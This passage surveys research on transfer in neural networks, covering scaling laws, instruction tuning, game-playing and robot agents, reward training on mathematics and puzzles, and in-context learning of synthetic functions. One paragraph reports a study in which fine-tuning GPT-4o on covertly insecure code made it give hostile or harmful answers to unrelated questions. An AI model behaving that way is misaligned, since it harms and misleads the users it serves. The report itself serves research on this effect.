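In the equation D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β, D_T is the number of characters of Python that pre-training replaced, D_F is the number used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. With 100 million weights and 1 million characters of Python for fine-tuning, D_F^α is about 12 and N^β is about 1,096, so D_T is about 250 million characters.

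| Weights | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Python that pre-training replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 250 million | 250 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 380 million | 38 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 600 million | 600 |

The ratio falls quickly as the amount of Python grows, so pre-training matters most when there is little Python to train on. The formula is approximate. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, it gives a ratio of about 475, while Hernandez and colleagues put the ratio at roughly 1,000.

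Snippets of Python in the text could have produced the same effect without any transfer. To check this, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, about the amount needed to explain the performance of their larger networks before fine-tuning. If the text had already contained that much, the addition would have doubled the effective amount of Python. Instead, the effective amount rose by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer.

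Pre-training could also hurt performance. Networks with 1 million weights did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained, once they had more than 100 million characters of Python to train on. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the weights seem to lose their ability to adapt. They did not test whether better training settings would have prevented this, and large networks may behave differently.

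Later work has changed the form of the law. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the loss of a network with 2.8 billion weights as follows, where p is the amount of pre-training and f the amount of fine-tuning data:

L = (A·p^(−a) + G)·f^(−b) + E

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* calls G the transfer gap. E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. As p grows without limit, the term with A vanishes but G remains. For example, with invented values of 1.5 for the pre-training term, 0.5 for G, 0.4 for f^(−b) and 1 for E, the loss is (1.5 + 0.5) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8. Unlimited pre-training would lower it to 1.2, and only more fine-tuning data could bring it closer to 1. If this form is right, pre-training on one kind of data can never fully replace training on another unless G is zero. The paper notes that a different formula might predict the results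 better.

For images, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) also finds power laws in the amount of pre-training data, the size of the network and the amount of fine-tuning data. More pre-training data usually helped more than a larger network or more fine-tuning data. All these laws describe how transfer grows with scale for particular pairs of datasets, so they can't predict the result for a pair that nobody has measured.

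### Learning faster and succeeding at once

Doing a new task correctly without any practice is a stronger achievement than learning it with less practice, and critics of deep learning usually have the stronger achievement in mind. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants who had heard two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as ABA recognised the pattern in syllables they had never heard. A simple network trained on similar sequences failed with new syllables.

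In *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*, Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022) measured both kinds of success with the same networks. Each image was an 8-by-8 grid containing one coloured shape made of one to four squares. A small network was trained to identify the shape, its size and its colour. In each experiment, the researchers left something out of the training data, tested the network on what they had left out, and then trained it on the full data.

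| Left out of training | Shapes named correctly without practice | Steps to learn them, pre-trained | Steps to learn them, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shapes in one half of the grid | Chance level | 100,000 at best | At least 600,000 |
| One of the nine shapes | 0% | 233,000 on average | 517,000 on average |
| Half of each shape's orientations | 73% (chance is 14%) | 350,000 | 1,000,000 |

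The networks failed in the untrained half of the grid because gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it carries. The inputs from that half were always zero during training, so their weights kept their random starting values. A convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, should have less trouble with this test. In the second experiment, the networks had learned never to use the missing shape's name, but they still got its size and colour right every time.

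Huang and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned representations of shape that were useful beyond the training cases, but had difficulty applying them to new cases. The faster learning supports this. The difficulty also resembles that in the tumour experiments, where people remembered the general's plan but didn't think to use it. A one-sentence hint was enough for most of those people, but the networks in the third experiment needed the equivalent of more than 10,000 encounters with each new orientation. These networks had only 32 hidden units and had never trained on anything else, so the result is little evidence about how a large language model would do.

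Researchers have tried to get immediate success from language models through instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks at once, each beginning with an instruction in ordinary language. The instruction identifies the task, as the switch s does. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google used this method to build FLAN, a network with 137 billion weights. They grouped more than 60 datasets by type of task and, to test FLAN on one group, tuned it only on the others. Without any worked examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

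Training on more types of task improved results on the withheld types. But the same training worsened the performance of networks with 8 billion weights or fewer on withheld types. The team suggested that the training tasks had used up the small networks' capacity, which would be a case of negative transfer. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because T0, which Victor Sanh and colleagues built in the same year with 11 billion weights and a different design, often outperformed networks up to 16 times its size on types of task it had not been tuned on.

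The withheld types of task were absent only from the second optimisation, instruction tuning. The pre-training text came largely from the web and probably contained many summaries, translations and answered questions. Instruction tuning may therefore have taught FLAN and T0 to use existing skills when asked, rather than teaching them new ones. That would still be a gain, since both the people in the tumour experiments and the small shape networks failed to use what they had already learned.

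Fine-tuning can also unintentionally change how a network responds on other subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The network then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Both sets of examples contained the same kind of insecure code, so the network must have learned something more general from the context than how to write bad code. The training loss was calculated only on the coding examples, so the researchers could discover the wider change only by testing the network on other subjects.

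## Whether practice on many tasks carries over to new ones

Researchers also look for useful transfer by training one network on many tasks, either by having it copy demonstrations or by rewarding success, and then testing it on tasks they left out. If training only fits a network to the tasks it practised, its scores on the new ones shouldn't rise.

In 2022 Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network, Gato, on hundreds of tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato showed that a single set of weights can hold many skills, but there was little evidence that training on some tasks improved performance on others. A network that stored hundreds of unrelated skills would have done as well.

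Later systems usually start from a network that already has broad abilities. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Gemini, Google's language model, to play three-dimensional video games from the picture on the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. The model trained in seven commercial games and three research environments, mostly by copying recordings of people. The team also had to mix in some of Gemini's original training material, because the model would otherwise have lost some of its earlier abilities.

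They then tested it in two games it had never played, Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA, and report that it could carry out tasks in both. Earlier game-playing networks, which started from random weights, largely failed outside the settings they had trained in. Minecraft is a weak test of transfer from the other games, since the web is full of advice on how to play it. ASKA only became available in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained much less about it. But ASKA, like the training games, involves gathering materials, crafting tools, building and fighting. The network may have succeeded because of its practice on those games, what Gemini had already learned, or both.

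### From mathematics to other subjects

Companies train language models heavily on mathematics, partly because a computer can easily check the answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked solutions, while reinforcement learning has it write its own solutions and rewards it when the final answer is right.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published networks and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. The networks trained by reward carried over more of their gains, but they also differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers therefore trained one copy of the same network, Qwen3-14B, by reward and another by imitation, using the same mathematics problems. For imitation, they used only solutions with correct answers, produced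 by a larger network, Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Subject | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
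| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Training by reward and training by imitation both improved the network's mathematics, but only training by reward also raised every other score in the table. Imitation raised the science and planning scores and lowered the rest.

Some of these changes may have little to do with reasoning. HaluEval questions have yes or no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A network that scores 2.3% has probably stopped answering in the required format. The jump in planning scores may also be partly due to answer format, since it was similar for both methods.

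Other experiments deal with this problem better. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a network was trained on one mathematical task and tested on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems that it already answered in the right form before this training. Training that included rewards raised its GSM8K score from 83% to 88%, while training by imitation alone left it at 82%. The improvement did transfer to a different task, but both tasks were mathematical.

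*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares four ways of training one network by reward, using prompts ranging from mathematics to ordinary chat. All four raised every mathematics and programming score by similar amounts. The network's score rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0% on MATH500, and from 58.5% to between 78.0% and 84.2% on HumanEval, a programming test. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, whereas only 1.8% of answers before training had sound reasoning in the wrong form.

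This transfer is broad, but if training on chat improves mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics problems does, the network can't have learned much new mathematics from either. More likely, as with FLAN, it learned to make better use of what it had already learned. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts also rose, so the training did more than make it consistently give an answer it already gave most of the time.

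### Whose solutions the network learns from

Huan and colleagues compared the networks' word probabilities before and after training, and found that imitation changed them much more than reward did. This may explain the difference in transfer. A network that learns by reward trains on text it generated itself, so training mostly strengthens ways of answering that it already had. Imitation trains it to write like another network, which can disrupt skills unrelated to mathematics.

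If so, imitation should be much less harmful when the network copies its own text. The experiments in *ROSS* (2026) support this. When a network imitated solutions from its own reward training on mathematics, its scores rose on every programming and instruction-following test. The same method with programming solutions had mixed effects on mathematics, lowering one competition score by 1.8 points and raising two others by 1.6 and 2.7. Reward and imitation therefore differ partly in whether the network learns from its own text or somebody else's.

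Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small networks to pick the best of several proposed answers. Practice on mathematics made them better at picking programs, but practice on programs helped little with mathematics. Training on programs gave poorer feedback, because a faulty program can pass its tests, whereas the computer could judge mathematics answers reliably. The result therefore doesn't show that mathematics is the more general skill.

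### From one kind of puzzle to another

Mathematics and programming are so common in pre-training text that it's hard to tell what a network learned afterwards. Computer-generated puzzles give researchers more control. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) used six categories of visual puzzle to train a network that reads images and text. Algorithmic puzzles require following a procedure on a grid, cognition puzzles include rotating shapes mentally, and geometry puzzles involve measuring figures. Graph puzzles involve tasks like finding the shortest route through a network of points. The other two categories are logic puzzles like Sudoku and multi-step puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi.

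Each category contains 8 to 23 kinds of puzzle. The researchers withheld two kinds from each category, trained the network by reward on the remaining kinds in one category at a time, and then tested it on the withheld kinds from every category. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

| Trained on (kinds of puzzle) | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles | Average for the other five |
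|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (19) | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 | +5.6 |
| Graphs (21) | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| Puzzles (21) | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
| Logic (15) | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 | +3.6 |
| Cognition (8) | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 | +3.3 |
| Geometry (6) | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 | +1.1 |
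| *Score before training* | *3.6* | *31.6* | *5.3* | *1.2* | *36.7* | *7.5* | |

When the network practised one category and was tested on another, its score rose in 25 of 30 cases and fell in five. The largest loss, 3.4 points, came from training on geometry and testing on multi-step puzzles. A plausible explanation, which Meng and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that geometry teaches the network to read an answer straight off the picture, a method that fails when a puzzle needs several steps.

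They also conclude that cognition puzzles transfer best because they call on many different skills. But their measure of transfer includes the network's gain on the category it practised. Without that gain, cognition drops from first place to fifth, while geometry stays last. This second ranking is a little unfair to cognition, because every other category still gets credit for gains on the cognition tests, where scores rose most easily.

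The number of kinds of puzzle in training predicts the average gain better. The three categories with 19 or more kinds had the largest average gains, followed in order by the categories with 15, 8 and 6 kinds. Six categories are too few to separate the effect of the number of kinds from the effect of their content, and the published tables give no margin of error.

How much practice helps also depends a lot on the test. Cognition and logic scores rose by at least 4.6 points whatever the network had practised, while graph scores barely changed, even after practice on graphs. A gain that follows any kind of practice probably reflects something basic, such as reading the picture or stating the answer properly, rather than a skill that two categories share.

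Meng and colleagues ran a similar test with four games that take many moves. In FrozenLake the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban the player pushes crates into place. In 2048 the player merges numbered tiles, and in Minesweeper the player locates hidden mines. The table shows the score on each game after training on one of them.

| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
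|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Practising any other game raised the FrozenLake score by more than 25 points. For the other games, practising a different game helped far less than practising the game itself. The Minesweeper score rose by 41 points after practice on Minesweeper, but by at most 6.5 after practice on any other game. Practice on FrozenLake lowered the 2048 score, perhaps because cautious single steps are a poor way to rearrange a whole board.

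### From simple worlds to harder ones

Transfer should be easier when the new task is a harder version of the old one. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in TextWorld, a text adventure in which a player types commands to move between rooms, handle objects and complete a quest. They could set the numbers of rooms, objects and quest steps separately.

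Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion weights in a simple world with 2 rooms, 3 objects and a 4-step quest. Its success rate there rose from 17% to 88%. They then tested it in harder worlds, along with a second copy trained in a world with 8 rooms.

| Test world | Before training | Trained with 2 rooms, 3 objects | Trained with 8 rooms, 3 objects | Trained in the test world itself |
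|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 rooms, 3 objects, 4 steps | 7% | 51% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects, 4 steps | 8% | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 8 rooms, 12 objects, 4 steps | 3% | 27% | 51% | 51% |
| 4 rooms, 6 objects, 8 steps | 1% | 12% | 21% | 59% |

Practice with 8 rooms carried over almost completely to worlds with more objects. The network trained with 8 rooms had never dealt with more than 3 objects, but in the world with 8 rooms and 12 objects it did as well as one trained there. It did much worse when the quest had 8 steps instead of 4. Its skills at exploring and handling objects transferred, but it seems to have needed separate practice at carrying out a longer plan.

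Demonstrations changed this result. A network that copied 100 solutions in the simple world, with no reward training, succeeded 95% of the time there and 55% of the time on the 8-step quests. The network that learned from 5,000 rewarded attempts in the simple world succeeded on 12% of those quests. So imitation transferred better than reward here, the opposite of what Huan and colleagues found with mathematics. A mixture of 60 demonstrations and 400 rewarded attempts reached 59%, as much as direct training on the longer quests. The figures are erratic, though, with 80 demonstrations giving 29%, less than either 60 or 100. They show that a network trained on short quests can complete long ones, but not how many demonstrations it needs.

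Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a network on 3,553 demonstrations from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and then trained it by reward in another text game, TextWorld. Its performance collapsed, and the same happened when they reversed the order of the games. The two games would look similar to a person, since both involve finding and moving things. The researchers think the network had learned habits that conflicted with the new game's rules.

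### Robots that learn to pick things up

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied transfer with simulated robot arms. They started from π0.5, a network by the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Their tasks were to pick up household objects in various rooms, and π0.5 succeeded on about 30% of them before further training.

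The researchers compared three ways for the robot to learn from its own attempts:

- **Imitation:** the network copies its successful attempts.
- **Critic selection:** π0.5 stays unchanged and proposes 32 actions at a time. A second network, the critic, which has learned to estimate how well an action will turn out, picks the best.
- **Critic training:** the critic's ratings are used to change the robot network itself, so that it proposes better actions.

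They trained the robot on between 1 and 144 tasks. With 144 tasks, it practised on 12 objects in 12 rooms each.

After practice on a single task, the robot often did worse with new objects than before. As the number of tasks grew, the methods with a critic went from making the robot forget to making it improve. Critic training raised success by up to 58 points for familiar objects in new rooms and by up to 39 points for objects the robot had never practised on, much more than imitation did.

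The results for individual objects suggest that skills carry over between similar objects. Success with forks and knives rose sharply once the training tasks included spatulas, which need a similar grip. With critic selection, success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew to include soap dispensers and similar shapes. But after critic training, the robot succeeded with wine bottles 12% of the time, well below its starting rate.

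Korniak and colleagues also used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that resemble each other much less and often differ in layout, goal and movements. With up to 64 training tasks, neither imitation nor critic selection improved performance on new ones. Imitation caused substantial forgetting, while critic selection caused very little.

This is the clearest failure of transfer among these experiments, but it has more than one possible cause. After training on 64 LIBERO tasks, critic selection had barely improved on the training tasks themselves, so it had little to transfer. The researchers also didn't try critic training, their best method, on LIBERO. The result shows that 64 loosely related tasks were not enough for these two methods, but not whether 1,000 would be.

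Robots can also learn from recordings of other robots and of people. In 2023 a group of laboratories pooled recordings from 22 types of robot in the Open X-Embodiment project. A network trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the laboratories' own methods, at least where a laboratory had little data. In late 2025 researchers at Physical Intelligence added videos of people to a robot network's training. The videos helped only if the network had already trained on a wide variety of robots, scenes and tasks. In that case, adding them nearly doubled its performance in situations that only the videos covered. In both projects the body changed more than the task did, so they are closer to the tests with new rooms and objects than to LIBERO.

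### Number and variety of tasks

More tasks usually bring more training data and more variety, which makes it hard to tell what causes the transfer. A few of these experiments held the amount of practice fixed.

Wang and Ammanabrolu trained networks in ALFWorld on equal amounts of data from one, four or six types of chore. The networks began with a success rate of 44% at picking something up and putting it elsewhere. Training on that chore alone raised the rate to 63%, and training on all six types raised it to 76%. Training on four other types, such as heating and cooling things, raised it to 82%. To heat an object, the player has to find it, pick it up and put it in an appliance, so those chores include most of the steps of the simpler one.

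But variety did not always help. In TextWorld, a network that split its practice between a world with many rooms and one with many objects succeeded 34% of the time in a world with many of both. A network that practised only in the world with many rooms succeeded 51% of the time, because it had more time to learn the skill that transferred best.

The kind of variety matters too. With eight training tasks, the robot did better in new rooms if it had practised with one object in eight rooms, and better with new objects if it had practised with eight objects. For critic selection, the difference was 6.6 points in new rooms and 9.4 points with new objects. Practising in even 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects, while critic training on eight objects helped with both new objects and new rooms.

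The evidence from programming is too limited to settle much. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a network to repair software, using problems from either one project or five. The network solved 11% of a mixed set of problems after training on one project and 22% after training on five. However, the five projects included every project in the test, so the result is little evidence of how well practice carries over to new ones. The test also had only 25 problems, so the 11-point gap amounts to about three problems.

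Baxter's guarantee can't explain why a few dozen tasks were enough, because it requires far more for networks with billions of shared weights. The most likely explanation is that pre-training had already supplied most of the useful features, and the later tasks taught the networks which ones to use.

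## Whether one network can hold, select and combine several models

Broad pre-training makes it hard to tell which skills a network already had, so some researchers train small networks from scratch on computer-generated functions. Because they know every kind of function in the training data, they can test separately whether the network holds several domain models, selects the right one for a new case, and combines two of them into a new one.

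### Learning a function from examples in the input

Shivam Garg and colleagues devised the usual set-up in 2022. A computer picks a function f at random, applies it to random inputs, and writes the sequence x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has to predict each f(x) from x and the pairs before it. If every function multiplies x by some number, the sequence 1, 3, 2, 6, 5 should continue with 15. Each sequence uses a new function, so the network has to infer it through in-context learning.

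Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, mixed several families of functions in the training data. Their network had 9.5 million weights and trained on about a billion sequences. In one experiment, each input was a list of 20 numbers and the output was a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

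Half of the sequences came from dense functions, in which all 20 coefficients were nonzero, and half from sparse functions, in which only two were. The sequences did not indicate which kind of function they came from.

The difference matters when examples are few. Sixteen examples can't determine 20 unknown coefficients, so a learner can only approximate a dense function. For a sparse function, three examples are enough in principle. There are 190 ways to choose two inputs out of 20, two examples fix the coefficients for each choice, and the third rules out the wrong choices. A learner that expects only sparse functions does badly on dense ones, and one that expects only dense functions needs far more examples than necessary for sparse ones. Networks that Yadlowsky and colleagues trained on one family alone had these weaknesses.

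The network trained on both families did about as well on each as the specialist for that family, and the specialists were close to the best known statistical methods. This held for different numbers of examples and different mixtures of the two families. The formula that held both a line and a square needed a second input, s, to select which one applied. This network instead inferred which family applied from the examples, with almost no loss of accuracy.

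This is strong evidence that a single set of weights is enough, at least for two families this simple. However, on sparse functions, networks with 0.2 million and 1.2 million weights did clearly worse than the one with 9.5 million.

### Choosing between memory and reasoning

One network can also hold two methods for answering the same kind of question. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied transitive inference in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. An example is concluding that Leo is taller than Owen after hearing that Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen. A learner using the geometric method has stored a rank for each item and compares the two ranks, while a learner using the algebraic method works through the stated relations one at a time.

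The two methods produce opposite patterns of error. If each stored rank is off by a random error of typically one place, the learner will order two neighbouring items correctly about 76% of the time, and two items four places apart more than 99% of the time. If it instead reasons through the relations and gets each step right 95% of the time, it will be right 95% of the time for neighbours but only 81% of the time for items four places apart.

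Russin and colleagues first trained small transformers to reason through relations given in the input, then trained them on one fixed ordering of seven items. When the transformers compared two of those seven items, accuracy rose with the distance between them in the ordering. When the items were new and the relations were given in the input, accuracy fell with distance. Forty people who learned an ordering of seven items showed both patterns, as did 15 of 18 language models on similar questions. The small transformers show that one set of weights can hold both methods and use each where it fits. But they were explicitly trained to reason step by step, so they can't show whether a network would discover both methods unaided. The language models are better evidence that one would, since nobody had trained them specifically for this task.

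Selection was less reliable when the input conflicted with memory. If the input reversed a familiar ordering and the small networks had to answer at once, they mostly gave the answer from memory. They could avoid this by reasoning through the relations before answering, and they needed more steps for items further apart.

### A line plus a cosine

To test whether a network can combine models, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained one on functions of a single number, half of them straight lines through the origin and half cosine waves. The network learned to predict both kinds well. The researchers then gave it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a cosine, a kind of function that was not in its training data.

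Take half of 2x and half of 2cos(2πx). Their sum is

f(x) = x + cos(2πx)

The table compares it with the best-fitting line through the origin, y = 1.27x, and the best-fitting cosine of the right frequency, y = 1.17cos(2πx). Both fits use only the first five points.

| x | Line plus cosine | Best line | Best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.63 | −1.17 |
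| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.53 | 1.17 |

At x = 2, the right answer is 3, but the line gives 2.53 and the cosine gives 1.17, so selecting either family fails. Averaging the predictions also fails, because 3 is larger than both. The average is a sum of a line and a cosine, but the wrong one, because each was fitted to all of the data instead of only its own part. A learner that could add the families would need to find only the slope of the line and the height and frequency of the wave. If it knows the frequency, the point at x = 0 gives a height of 1, the point at x = 0.25 gives a slope of 1, and the prediction at x = 2 is exactly right.

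The network had learned to select a model but not to combine models. It did reasonably well when one part of the sum was much larger than the other, so that a line or a cosine alone was nearly correct, but its predictions were erratic when both parts mattered.

In the experiment with 20 inputs, the network's predictions fell between those of the sparse and dense specialists when a function had about four nonzero coefficients. The network could do this without creating a new kind of function, because a blend of two linear functions is still linear.

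The training data explain the failure fairly well. Every training sequence came from a single family, so an ability to add families would never have lowered the loss. The result therefore doesn't show that a transformer couldn't learn to add them from other data. Nobody gave people the same test either, and a person who recognises a steady rise with a yearly cycle in a shop's sales has usually seen such charts before.

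The network also made poor predictions for cosines that oscillated much faster or slower than those in training, though it still predicted well at fairly rare frequencies. The average training frequency was 1, and only about 100 of the billion sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network had evidently not learned the cosine as a formula that works at any frequency.

### Leaving the training range within one family

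Linear functions gave a more encouraging result. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on functions that multiply ten inputs by ten coefficients and add up the products. They scaled each list of coefficients, w, to a length of 1, so that every task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks all came from a cap around one pole. The cap's half-angle is the angle between the pole and the cap's edge, so 90° covers half the sphere and 180° covers all of it. After training, they tested the networks on tasks from the whole sphere, giving them about 50 examples of each task.

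Networks trained on caps with a half-angle below about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the pole. When the researchers added random noise to the answers, the threshold was about 135°. The threshold is approximate because they varied the half-angle in steps of 15°.

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, so training left out only about 6% of the possible tasks. But the change came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where such a cap contains 75% of the surface. The share of possible tasks included in training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

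The success outside the cap is surprising because the best possible learner for the training distribution, a Bayesian one, would fail there. It gives each task a starting probability and multiplies it by how well the task predicts the examples. Since all training tasks come from the cap, every task outside it gets a starting probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

In a 120° cap, every task has a coefficient of at least cos 120°, or −0.5, along the pole's direction, and so does any average of those tasks. If the true task lies directly opposite the pole and the input is one unit in the pole's direction, the right answer is −1, but the Bayesian learner can't predict below −0.5, however many examples it is given. The network gets close to −1 because training did not turn it into the ideal learner for its own training data.

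Instead, the network behaved much like ordinary least squares, the standard method of choosing the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. Least squares ignores where the coefficients came from. Without noise, ten examples are enough for it to find all ten coefficients, so knowing about the cap helps only when examples are scarce. In such cases, networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares, but they failed elsewhere. Knowing the limits of a wide cap helps little, which probably explains why the network learned the general method.

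The number of different training tasks mattered as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 further networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each. Networks with too few tasks fitted only their training tasks. Those with many tasks learned the rest of the cap if it was narrow, and the whole sphere if it was wide. The shift from learning the cap to learning the whole sphere happened at about the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers.

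These networks learned a rule that applies beyond their training distribution, which goes against the idea that training only fits a network to its data. But all the tasks belonged to one family, and one procedure solves them all, so the networks never had to combine two kinds of function. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) separates the question of whether a network trained on some functions of a family can learn the others from the question of whether a network trained on basic functions can learn their sums and products.

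In 2025 Hill, Eyre and Creager found that transformers failed even on linear tasks when these were at right angles to all the training tasks. The answers to such tasks depend only on features of the input that did not affect the answers during training, and the networks may have learned to ignore those features.

### Practice at combining

If a network doesn't learn to combine what it knows because combining never lowers its loss, the obvious remedy is to change the training so that combining does lower the loss. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, unlike people, can't systematically recombine what they know. A child who learns to skip, for example, immediately understands "skip twice". Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, responded with meta-learning for compositionality, a method that trains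 a network to practise this skill across many small languages.

The transformer had 1.4 million weights and trained on 100,000 episodes. Each episode had its own invented language with randomly generated rules. The network saw up to 14 instructions with their correct outputs, and then had to carry out new instructions in the same language. Because the words changed meaning between episodes, the network could do well only by working out each time what they meant and how they fitted together.

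In the language that Lake and Baroni used for testing, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words are functions:

- "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" gives red, red, red.
- "Blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green.
- "Kiki" puts what follows it in front of what precedes it, so "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red.

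To follow "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the learner first works out green, red, green, and then puts blue in front.

Twenty-five people learned this language from 14 examples and answered 80.7% of the new instructions correctly. The network averaged 82.4% when it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

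The match is close partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately included typical human mistakes in the training answers, at about the rate people make them. A more informative result is that the best of ten networks followed every instruction in a new grammar correctly when it gave its most probable answer each time.

They also tried the method on two existing tests. In SCAN, the model has to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions, and in COGS it has to turn English sentences into logical formulas. They made the practice episodes for both tests by swapping the meanings of words. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

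| What was new in the test | Ordinary training | Practice at combining |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that combine "jump" with other words (SCAN) | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| Commands with "around right" (SCAN) | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| Commands with "opposite right" (SCAN) | 100% | 0.06% |
| Nouns and verbs in unfamiliar roles or combinations (COGS) | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Both columns come from the same basic type of network, so its hypothesis space already contained functions that could combine words correctly, but ordinary training didn't find them. The complaint that one fixed hypothesis space is too narrow is therefore wrong for these tasks.

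However, the practised network got every answer wrong when SCAN required longer sequences of actions than it had seen, and when COGS used three new kinds of sentence structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its words and instructions are new. The method doesn't let a standard network handle unfamiliar kinds of episode.

The people who designed the practice therefore chose which kinds of combination the network would learn, and Roitblat could fairly count that choice as part of their contribution. But children also need practice. Lake and Baroni point out that children aren't born with an adult's ability to combine functions, and that people spend years in school learning mathematics and logic.

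### Writing down the middle step

Whether a network can combine functions also depends on whether it writes out its intermediate results. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply several functions in a row. In one version, each of six functions was a random table that replaced each letter with another.

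Suppose one table turns a into b, b into c and c into a, while another swaps a and b and leaves c alone. If we start with b, the first table gives c and the second leaves it as c. In the reverse order, b becomes a and then b again. The input specified the tables and their order, and the network had to output the result. Pruthi and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the possible sequences of a given length and tested it on the rest.

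Networks trained only on final results answered none of the new sequences correctly, at any length from two to six functions, while networks trained to write down every intermediate result were almost perfect. When the intermediate results are written down, each step only requires applying one familiar table to letters that are already there.

Earlier experiments sometimes found that networks could combine functions without intermediate steps. Pruthi and colleagues attribute many of these successes to different sequences of functions producing the same result. For example, sorting a word's letters and then taking the most frequent one gives the same result as taking the most frequent letter and then sorting, because a single letter is already in order. A network trained on the first sequence can therefore answer the second without combining anything. Networks trained on final results scored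 70% when every test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence for at least some inputs, but 4% when none was.

Networks that wrote down their steps still did worse when the sequences were much longer or shorter than in training, or when a function was in a position where it had rarely appeared.

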